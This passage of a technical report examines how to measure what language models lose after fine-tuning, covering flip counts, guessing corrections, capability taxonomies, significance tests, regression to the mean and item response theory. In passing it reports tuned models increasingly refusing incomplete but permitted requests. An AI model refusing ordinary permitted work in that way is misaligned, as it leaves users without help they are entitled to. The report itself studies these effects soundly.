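| All items | 100% | 15% | 5% |

The model loses 15% of the items and gains 5%, and all the gains are due to chance. Subtracting 2 points from each figure leaves 13% forgetting and 3% backward transfer, even though the model learned nothing.

The formula removes too little chance forgetting because it multiplies the lucky guesses by the error rate over the whole test, 30%. The model still does not know most of the items it guessed before, and it will get those wrong 75% of the time. Using 75% gives 5 points of chance forgetting (6.7% × 75%), which matches the table. The formula is exact only when the model guesses at everything.

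The correction lowers losses and gains equally, so the difference between them is still right unless one of them reaches zero. But that difference is just the change in accuracy, which the topline score already gave. Researchers count flips to measure losses and gains separately, and those separate measurements are wrong.

How much this matters in practice depends on how models guess. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, barely differs from the model it was trained from, and the study reports corrected losses of 1.3% and gains of 1.4%. If all the questions had four options, random guessing at its level of accuracy would leave losses and gains of about 3% each after the correction. Real models therefore seem to repeat their guesses more often than random guessing would, so the leftover error is probably smaller than in the worked example.

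### Losses by training stage and subject

With this correction, Harmon and colleagues measured nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which divide into about 100 subdomains. They compared each model with the one it was trained from. The ranges below come from their detailed results and show the lowest and highest total for any model in each stage:

| Training stage | Items lost | Items gained |
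|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| From a base model to an instruction-tuned one | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| From a base model to a reasoning model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The researchers describe most of these losses as low to moderate, and smaller than earlier continual-learning studies suggest. Larger models usually lost less. Blending the weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting, although it was the most effective remedy in Lin and colleagues' study of RLHF. In one case the blended model repeated words until it ran out of space, often without giving an answer. The researchers blended only two sets of weights at a time, while earlier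 work often combined eight or more.

Instruction tuning is the stage closest to alignment fine-tuning. It compares a base model with the developer's finished chat model, so it covers everything the developer did in between and cannot isolate the part meant for safety. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much a total can conceal:

| Area | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
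| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Language | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Maths | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Common sense | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Total | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Overall, gains slightly exceed losses, but in culture the model lost more than six items for each one it gained. The same pattern appears in larger models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 6.7% of items overall and gained 8.2%, but in culture it lost 15.2% and gained 3.0%. The guessing correction affects both columns equally, so it cannot explain an imbalance this large.

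The subdomain labels can mislead, though. "Culture" covers only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, both from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. "Knowledge" includes a task of counting objects. The researchers also grouped the subdomains partly by how similar their losses and gains were, which makes the areas look more distinct than groups chosen in advance would. It is safer to conclude only that instruction tuning damaged performance on a few specific tasks, and that the total score did not show it.

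Some of the gains may not reflect new ability either. The researchers gave the base models solved examples, because base models have trouble with questions presented without them, and told the tuned models to reason step by step. On MMLU, which supplies most of the maths tasks, the base models answered without writing out any reasoning. This difference could explain part of the 19.3% gain in maths. Harmon and colleagues attribute many of the gains to better elicitation, meaning that the tuned model is better at using what it already knew.

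Answer format can inflate losses in the same way, because a flip count includes answers in the wrong format as forgetting. OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on a large set of maths problems, lost 17.1% of the maths items and gained 6.9%. Maths training is unlikely to have destroyed that much mathematical ability. When the researchers read individual answers from narrowly trained models, they found some that gave a number where the test required a letter, and others that put the answer inside Python code.

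### Sorting losses by capability

Even a perfect flip count covers only what the benchmark tests. Thede and colleagues listed 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models and found that nine had measured factual knowledge, but only two had measured instruction-following. None had tested whether a model could still use software tools, keep to an agreement over several turns of conversation or cite sources properly. Their framework, CapTrack, assigns 28 existing benchmarks to a taxonomy with three groups:

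| Group | What it measures | Capabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted ideally | Knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, staying true to sources, coping with rewording, new subjects and other languages |
| WILL | What it does by default | Willingness to answer, how much relevant information it gives, length and style |
| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Following explicit rules, producing valid formats, using tools, remembering commitments, handling long documents, citing sources |

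Together the tests contain about 19,300 samples and produce 52 measures, 14 of which rely on another language model as judge. For each measure, CapTrack reports the relative change from the original model:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}}.$$

CapTrack measures relative change, so a drop from 80% to 76% and a drop from 20% to 19% both count as −5%. Its percentages are therefore not comparable with flip rates, which are shares of items. CapTrack labels a drop of 1 to 5% minor, 5 to 10% moderate, 10 to 20% major, and anything larger catastrophic.

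CapTrack tests seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. Their developers had already fine-tuned them for alignment. The researchers trained them further on legal or medical material mixed with general data, using either supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples or DPO on 126,000 preference pairs. CapTrack therefore measures the effects of specialised training on already aligned models, not the effects of safety tuning.

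Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage than DPO. The two methods used different data in the main experiments, so the researchers also ran a comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects and learning rate. The average change was −12.66% with supervised fine-tuning and about −2.5% with DPO. DPO may do less damage because it penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. This result does not settle which method is safer for safety tuning, because in Sun and colleagues' experiments, DPO on refusals reduced Qwen's instruction-following less than supervised fine-tuning did, but reduced Llama's much more.

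The damage also varied widely by capability and model family. These are the average changes after supervised fine-tuning on legal data:

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant information | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | WILL | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

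Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, and held steady in Qwen. Performance in other languages dropped by as much as 29.4% in Llama, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Gemma's score for attempting requests that left out necessary information fell by 54.9%, because the tuned models increasingly refused them. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning reversed some of the losses. Llama's loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant information ended 4.8% above the original level.

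The seven included the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% while its MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4%. Counting flips on MMLU-Pro would not have revealed that loss either, because the benchmark's questions are in English.

The legal subject matter does not seem to be the main cause of the damage. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same amount of data from Tülu 3, a general collection for instruction and preference training. Some capabilities suffered less than they had with the legal data, and others suffered more. This makes it more plausible that alignment fine-tuning generally has similar side effects, but these models, like those in the original experiment, had already been aligned.

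Some of what CapTrack counts as forgetting is not a loss of ability. A shorter answer with fewer bullet points may be an improvement, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. An overall figure such as −12.66% mixes those changes with wrong answers, so the separate scores are more informative. CAN and WILL are also hard to separate in practice, since a model that declines to answer a maths question gets the same zero as one that cannot solve it.

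Researchers would need to interpret some of CapTrack's measures differently for safety tuning. DPO on legal data lowered Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1%, which CapTrack rightly counts as a loss. Safety tuning is meant to raise that score, so its unwanted effects would be more likely to appear in the measures for incomplete requests, coverage and instruction-following, and in the CAN group.

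CapTrack's capability scores are still averages, and an average at any scale can hide changes in its parts. Its score for knowledge and skills combines factual questions, maths and programming. Most of the fall in that score after supervised fine-tuning came from maths and programming. When DPO followed, maths partly recovered, while programming did so less consistently. The combined score alone does not show which of the three changed. Like subject scores, CapTrack's categories are also fixed in advance, so they can miss damage that cuts across them.

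## Which changes on single questions are real and which are noise?

The same model usually changes some of its answers when it is run twice on the same test, so a changed answer after fine-tuning does not prove that fine-tuning caused it. To separate real changes from noise, researchers can run each question many times, test whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, and compare the reference model with itself. Studies that do this find that many changes are noise but some losses are real and large. These studies examined model compression, version updates and training on maths, not safety tuning.

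### Why an unchanged model changes its answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro at a low temperature of 0.3. About 20% of the results flipped each time, although 5,604 questions had the same result in all ten runs.

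At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answers never vary. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) counts answers lost in fine-tuning and uses greedy decoding to limit variation. Some variation remains in practice because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, servers often process one person's prompt in a batch with other people's, so an answer can depend on what else the server is doing.

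A tiny numerical difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where "know" was more probable than "have" on one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more probable on another (46.65% to 46.64%). In a reasoning model, one different token can change thousands of later ones. The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024 with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these combinations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points in a common 16-bit number format and did not vary in a 32-bit one.

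Recent models differ widely in how much their results vary between runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of results changed between two runs of the same models on 294 questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changed results, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

Harmless changes to the prompt also flip answers. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues tested models on 150 tasks that required a correct call to a software tool, changing only details of the prompt such as spacing or a label around the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score stayed between 79.7% and 81.7% across the four wordings, but the spread of the differences implies that about 3 to 4% of results changed between any two wordings.

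### Measuring one item with repeated runs

Repeated runs give each item an accuracy of its own. If a model answers an item correctly in *k* of *K* runs, its estimated accuracy and the binomial standard error of that estimate are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{K}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{K}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the accuracy that endless runs would give. For an item with 50% accuracy and ten runs, it is 0.16. A comparison of two models contains both models' errors:

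$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{before}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{after}}^2}.$$

The standard error of the difference is 0.22 in the example. If the model's true accuracy on an item hasn't changed, the measured difference will fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero about 95% of the time, so only a difference of more than 0.44 counts as a clear change. A fall from seven right answers in ten to two would qualify, but a fall to four would not. With 128 runs per model, the threshold drops to 0.12.

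*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated runs help to separate real changes from noise. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 maths problems, with no training between the tests. With one greedy run per test, the model seemed to lose nine problems and gain six. Yet one of the "lost" problems had an accuracy of 90% over 128 sampled runs in both tests. The researchers then compared the 128-run accuracies, and counted a problem as lost only if its accuracy fell from at least 50% to below 41%. By that rule, the model lost one problem and gained none.

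*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model's answers to the same question vary between runs, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs remove only prediction noise. This is the only noise that matters when testing whether a model lost the ability to answer particular questions. Claims about a whole skill must also account for data noise, because other questions on the same skill might have given a different result.

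Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For a model that scores about 50%, a difference must be at least 11 points to be significant if the analysis treats the two models' results as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Testing losses against gains

A single run per model is too little to judge one item, but it is enough to test the losses as a group against the gains. The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard method in 1947. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. Items with the same result both times reveal nothing about which model is better, so the test uses only the lost items (*L*) and gained items (*G*):

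$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The formula is an approximation that works poorly when there are few flips. Kübler and colleagues use the exact form, which gives the probability of at least *L* losses among *L* + *G* coin tosses:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{L+G}}\sum_{j=L}^{L+G}\binom{L+G}{j}.$$

In the hypothetical benchmark at the start of this report, one skill lost 12 items and gained 2, for which McNemar's test gives χ² = 7.1 and an exact *p* of 0.0065. The whole benchmark lost 62 items and gained 62, so its χ² is zero. The test detects only a net change in accuracy, so it misses losses that gains offset, just as the average does.

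This makes a non-significant result easy to misread. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 108 logic questions about shapes in four versions, one of which replaced words like "triangle" with invented ones like "marmal". They found no significant differences in the comparisons they ran McNemar's test on, and concluded that the models' behaviour was mostly stable. However, χ² would be zero even if a model answered only one half of the questions correctly in one version and only the other half in the next.

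Many results can flip without a loss of accuracy. Kübler and colleagues compared compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original on 25,282 items. Rerunning the original flipped 1.3% of the results. One compressed version flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (*p* = 0.00002).

For safety tuning, the test can sometimes be conclusive even without item-by-item results. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Qwen fell from about 144 correct SimpleQA answers to 34, so there were at most 144 losses and 34 gains. *L* + *G* is therefore at most 178 and χ² is at least 110²/178 = 68, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The same model's net loss of 38 IFEval prompts is less clear, because χ² could be anywhere from 3.4, which is not significant, to 38, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction.

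### Testing many items or skills at once

A 5% significance level flags about one in 20 tests even when nothing has changed. Testing 20 skills therefore produces one false alarm on average, and testing 2,000 items produces 100.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 skills the threshold becomes 0.0025, so the damaged skill's 20-point drop in the hypothetical benchmark, which has a p-value of 0.0065, is no longer significant. It would be significant if the developers had named that skill as a concern before looking at the results.

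The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It accepts that a chosen share *q* of the flagged results will be false on average. With *m* tests, it sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and flags that result and all those before it. This helps when many skills have changed, but a single damaged skill still has to pass almost the same bar as under Bonferroni.

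Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, applied the method to SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without extra written instructions. The agents scored lower on average with the instructions on 17 of 83 tasks. None of these drops was significant, even before the correction, while 26 improvements were significant after it. Each agent ran each task at most three times per condition, so the test could have missed real losses.

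Kübler and colleagues also test whether a model has got worse at any task in a suite. Their max-drop test finds the task with the strongest evidence of a fall, then simulates how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong in at least one task. For one compressed Llama model, pooling all the items gave a *p* of 0.21, but the max-drop test gave 0.014, as expected when damage is concentrated in one task. Like subject scores, the result depends on how researchers group the items.

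Single items can be tested in the same way if there are enough runs. Xu and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations of an untrained model, which gave 1,408 runs for each of 60 competition problems. They compared these with 128 runs of each trained model, using an exact test on each problem and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They looked for gains, but the same design works for losses. As a check, they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treated it as a trained one. The test flagged nothing in any of the 11 checks.

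Without such checks, a significant result can still be a fluke. The same team tested three times whether self-training had made a model less willing to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the 11.5-point drop was significant, and the other two measurements did not confirm it.

### Reliable changes between model versions

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Their standard tool is the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted it to benchmark items. For each model, the standard error of measurement is

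$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD}(\hat{p})\sqrt{1-r},$$

where SD is the spread of accuracies across items. The reliability *r* describes how closely the item accuracies from half of the runs match those from the other half, adjusted to the full number of runs. The index divides each item's change by the combined error of the two models:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}.$$

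Values above 1.96 count as reliable improvement and values below −1.96 as reliable deterioration.

Cacioli used 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and ran every model ten times on each item at a temperature of 0.7. The study covered two version updates, from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. It did not cover safety tuning.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
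|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Smallest change that counts as reliable | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Items always right or always wrong in both versions | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Remaining items | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 | 254 |
| Subject with more deteriorations than improvements | Physics | Law |

Average scores rose in both pairs, but performance fell on hundreds of items in each. In physics, Llama 3.1 improved on about two items for every three on which it got worse. In law, Qwen3 improved on four items for every five on which it got worse.

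Cacioli also compared the Llama classifications with a single greedy run of each version. The greedy runs showed no flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 items that the index classed as changed. They showed flips on 329 items, and the index classed 83 (25%) of these as unchanged. The paper's abstract describes this 25% as a share of the unchanged items, but 83 is only about 5% of those.

Some of the changes that the index counts as reliable may be noise. The index uses one error term for every item in a pair, and most items hardly vary. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 items wrong every time and 524 right every time. These stable items lower the error term, so a shift of 0.2 counts as reliable even for an item with 50% accuracy, where the binomial threshold is 0.44. Even if such an item's true accuracy stayed at 50%, two sets of ten runs would differ by 0.2 or more about half the time. At 90% accuracy,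 the chance is about a quarter.

The counts of changed items for Llama also conflict. The table's figures add up to 591, but elsewhere the paper reports 426, with about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations. The smaller count, which is used in the comparison with greedy decoding, would fit a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.2, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Cacioli's check against chance does not settle which changes are noise. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the deteriorations each time. For Qwen the 95th percentile was 299, so chance could produce the 254 deteriorations observed. But 560 Qwen items were classed as changed, and the 95th percentile for heads in 560 coin tosses is also almost exactly 299. The shuffling therefore seems to have kept the changes and randomised only their direction. Such a test can show whether gains outnumber losses,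 but not whether the changes are real.

For Llama, the paper reports that improvements (321) and deteriorations (270) both exceed the chance level of 229. But that level matches 426 coin tosses, and 321 and 270 add up to 591. The two counts that do add up to 426 are both below 229.

Even with these objections, there are too many large shifts for chance to explain. If all 2,000 items had a true accuracy of 50%, where noise is greatest, chance would move only about 83 of them by 0.5 or more. The median shift among the 426 Llama items was 0.50, so at least 213 moved that far. The median for Qwen was 0.90, far larger than chance can produce. Both updates therefore changed accuracy on many items, in both directions, while the average rose only slightly.

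The losses in physics and law are less certain. The mix of improved, unchanged and deteriorated items differed significantly between subjects in both pairs, but Cacioli did not test either loss separately. The 42% and 25% figures are rough because they depend on a cut-off that lets in noise. Still, greedy runs will miss some real losses, because an item's most probable answer may well stay the same when its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

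### Why items that were right look worse later

Chance helps produce another pattern in Cacioli's results. Among Llama items that the old version answered with an accuracy of 0.8 or more, 105 got worse and none improved, while among those at 0.2 or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Part of the reason is that an item near the top of the scale has little room to rise. The rest may be regression toward the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

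Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, and safety tuning doesn't change this. It gets about 700 items right in a run before tuning. In a run afterwards, it gets only about 490 of those 700 right, so it seems to have forgotten 30% of what it knew. But it also gets about 210 of the other 300 right, which keeps the total at about 700. The apparent loss arises only because the researcher selected items that the model happened to get right the first time. Any rate calculated over initially correct items can have this problem, including those reported by Sheng and Lu and by Cho and colleagues.

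The effect can account for a whole apparent loss. Zhang and Long selected agent-task combinations that scored at least 80% without instructions. Adding instructions appeared to lower their average score by 16.1 points. When the researchers used separate runs for selection and measurement, the change was only −0.5 points (95% interval −4.0 to +3.1). Combinations selected because they had got worse changed by −56.2 points on the original runs and −9.9 points on separate ones (interval −16.8 to −2.7). Most of that apparent loss disappeared, but some of it was probably real, since the interval excludes zero.

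One remedy is therefore to select questions with one set of runs and measure accuracy with another. Xu and colleagues ran a model eight times on each of 10,999 maths problems to find those it solved about half the time. They kept 1,163, measured accuracy on them again with 128 new runs, and used only the new figures as the baseline.

The other remedy is a same-model control, in which researchers repeatedly evaluate the unchanged reference model with the same items, prompts, settings and selection rules, and count the apparent losses. Only losses beyond that number can be due to tuning. On those 1,163 problems, the unchanged model lost a median of 8. After two forms of self-training, in which the model learned from its own solutions, it lost 106 and 88. The version that lost 106 had gained 5.6 points in average accuracy. The researchers chose problems near the model's limit, so an ordinary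 benchmark would probably show a smaller share of losses.

One repeat of the reference model may not be enough. Xu and colleagues first estimated the noise at 5 lost problems, then at 8 when they used as many evaluations as the trained models had. The tuned model also needs repeats, because noise can differ between versions of a model. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting the server flipped none of one model's decisions in its 16-bit version but up to 20 in its 4-bit version.

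A same-model control does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Xu and colleagues repeated one self-training method with three random seeds and scored all three on the same 175 problems. One run lost about half as many problems as it gained, while the other two lost more than they gained. To attribute a loss to safety tuning in general rather than to one training run, developers would have to repeat the tuning as well as the test.

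## What does item response theory add to counting right answers?

A flip count treats every lost answer alike, but failing a question that nearly every model gets right is stronger evidence of damage than failing one that few do. Item response theory (IRT) uses many models' results to estimate how hard each item is. Researchers can then predict how many answers a model of a given ability should get right in each skill, and look for skills where a tuned model falls short. But basic IRT gives each model a single ability score, which can hide a loss just as an average does. Newer methods estimate a separate ability for each skill. A study of 3,811 models using one of these methods found few clear losses from instruction tuning, but it did not isolate safety tuning.

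### From ability and difficulty to a probability

The one-parameter formula, or Rasch model, uses one number for the language model's ability (θ) and one for the item's difficulty (*b*). Only the gap between them matters:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Researchers often set the scale so that abilities average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty. On an item of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance and a model with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance.

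The two-parameter formula adds discrimination (*a*), which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With a discrimination of 2, the stronger model's chance on the same item rises to 88% and the weaker model's falls to 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item does little to separate the two.

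Even a very weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck. The three-parameter formula therefore adds a floor (*c*), which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) defines as the chance of success for a minimally capable model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

On an item with a discrimination of 2 and a floor of 0.25, the model with an ability of 1 has a 91% chance of answering correctly. For a model with an ability of −2, the floor raises the chance from 2% to 26%. This formula lets the floor differ between items, unlike the guessing correction that Harmon and colleagues use. A tempting wrong option can push an item's floor below 25%.

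A four-parameter version also has a ceiling, the chance that even an extremely strong model gives the answer marked as correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the ceiling to look for wrong answer keys. They collected results from 114 models on 20,986 items and fitted each usable item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger models choose the keyed answer less often than weaker ones, so the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' judgements. In one item, the answer marked as correct is that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. If a tuned model stopped giving that answer, a flip count would record the improvement as forgetting.

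### Estimating item properties from many models

Researchers estimate these numbers from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. They look for the abilities and item properties that make the whole table most probable. If *x* is the result in a cell and *P* is the predicted chance of a correct answer there, the quantity to maximise is

$$\prod_{\text{cells}} P^{x}(1-P)^{1-x}.$$

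Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this can fail even for a language model that keeps no memory between questions, because two items may both depend on something besides general ability. For example, both items might be about the same chemical reaction.

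In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) hold the item properties fixed and find the best ability estimate for each model, then hold the abilities fixed and find the best estimates of each item's properties, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. A common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, estimates the item properties by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.

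Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used marginal maximum likelihood on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They chose the two-parameter formula because discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items in every benchmark, while adding a guessing floor clearly improved the fit on only one benchmark. However, the one-parameter formula scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

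A pool of 192 models is small enough to make the estimates unstable. If an item happens to split a small pool perfectly into stronger and weaker models, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed the instability by randomly dividing their models into two halves, picking the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and estimating the same items' discrimination from the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar test. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

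In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated four properties for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 models, so they had at most 12 right-or-wrong results per item to determine four numbers. When they repeated the estimation on random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. The estimates therefore do not depend much on which items are included, but a different set of 12 models could still give very different numbers.

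### Looking for a loss in one tuned model

To look for damage in a tuned model, researchers can take item properties from a pool that includes neither the tuned model nor its reference model. Keeping those properties fixed, they find the ability that best fits the tuned model's answers to the whole benchmark. The formula then gives its chance of success on every item. Adding up these chances over the items in one skill gives the expected number of correct answers, *E*. If the model actually got *O* right, the standardised shortfall is

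$$z = \frac{E-O}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{items}} P(1-P)}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. In the hypothetical benchmark from the start of this report, the tuned model got 800 of 1,000 items right but only 30 of the 50 in the damaged skill. Suppose its ability is 1, every item has a discrimination of 1, and the 50 items have three levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Items | Chance of success | Expected correct | Variance |
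|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 20 | 95.3% | 19.1 | 0.90 |
| −0.4 | 20 | 80.2% | 16.0 | 3.17 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50.0% | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| All | 50 | | 40.1 | 6.58 |

The shortfall is 10.1 answers and the standard deviation is √6.58 = 2.57, so *z* is 3.9. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The result remains clearly significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 skills, whereas the result of McNemar's test on the same skill does not.

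However, the result shows only that the tuned model is weak in this skill compared with the pool, and it might have been weak before tuning. The reference model also got 800 items right, so it has the same ability, but its 40 correct answers in the skill leave a shortfall of only 0.1. The shortfall grew by 10 answers. If the two models' errors are independent, the variance of that change is 2 × 6.58 and *z* falls to 2.8. The equivalent figure for McNemar's test is 2.7, the square root of its χ² of 7.1. When both models' answers are available, IRT provides about the same evidence here as counting flips.

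IRT is more useful when the reference model is unavailable or when the two models answered different items. It also helps when overall ability has changed, because the expected score changes too, and comparing the actual score with it shows whether one skill fell further than the rest.

Land and Bikel used a similar procedure to compare different models. They held the item properties fixed and estimated each model's ability separately on 32 benchmark subsets, with a prior that pulled each estimate towards the model's overall ability. Without such a prior, the tuned model in the example would have an ability of about −0.25 in the damaged skill, 1.25 below its overall level. The six reward models, which predict human preferences between answers, did better than their average on preference tests and worse on factual tests such as school maths. Their deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5. On an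 item with a discrimination of 1, a fall of 0.5 would lower an 80% chance of success to 71%. The procedure can therefore detect moderate specialisation, but Land and Bikel did not test it on a model before and after tuning.

### Why one ability score can hide a loss

Under the one-parameter formula, models that take the same test and get the same number of items right always receive the same ability. The reference and tuned models in the example are therefore indistinguishable by ability, as they were by average score. The two-parameter formula gives more weight to items with high discrimination. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with equal accuracy can then receive different abilities. Weighting does not prevent gains from cancelling losses, though. Takayama and Shimizu show that, with no prior, the best-fitting ability satisfies

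$$\sum_{\text{items}} a(x-P) = 0,$$

so the weighted shortfalls and surpluses always add up to zero. In the example, the other 19 skills have a combined surplus of 10.1 answers, which exactly offsets the damaged skill's shortfall. A loss spread evenly over every skill would instead lower the ability score and leave little or no shortfall in any of them. Developers therefore need to check both the ability score and the shortfalls.

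Describing each model by a single ability also implies that a stronger model has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give counterexamples from the reasoning benchmark BBH in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

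They also compared two versions of Mistral 7B with different preference training, which differed by 17 correct answers overall and by four on a task about humorous changes to names. On that task, one version did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. A shortfall in one skill could therefore reflect a preference for certain answer letters, which developers can check for by scoring the skill's items separately for each correct letter.

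To find such patterns, Luo and colleagues place models and items on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between them from the ability part of the formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b-\text{distance})}}.$$

A model does better on items close to it on the map than its overall ability suggests. On the map with 1,348 models, items with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", were often close together. The researchers estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers. When they removed this contribution, two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

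### One ability for each skill

Multidimensional IRT replaces the single ability with a list of abilities, and gives each item a weight for each one. With two abilities, the formula is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+d)}},$$

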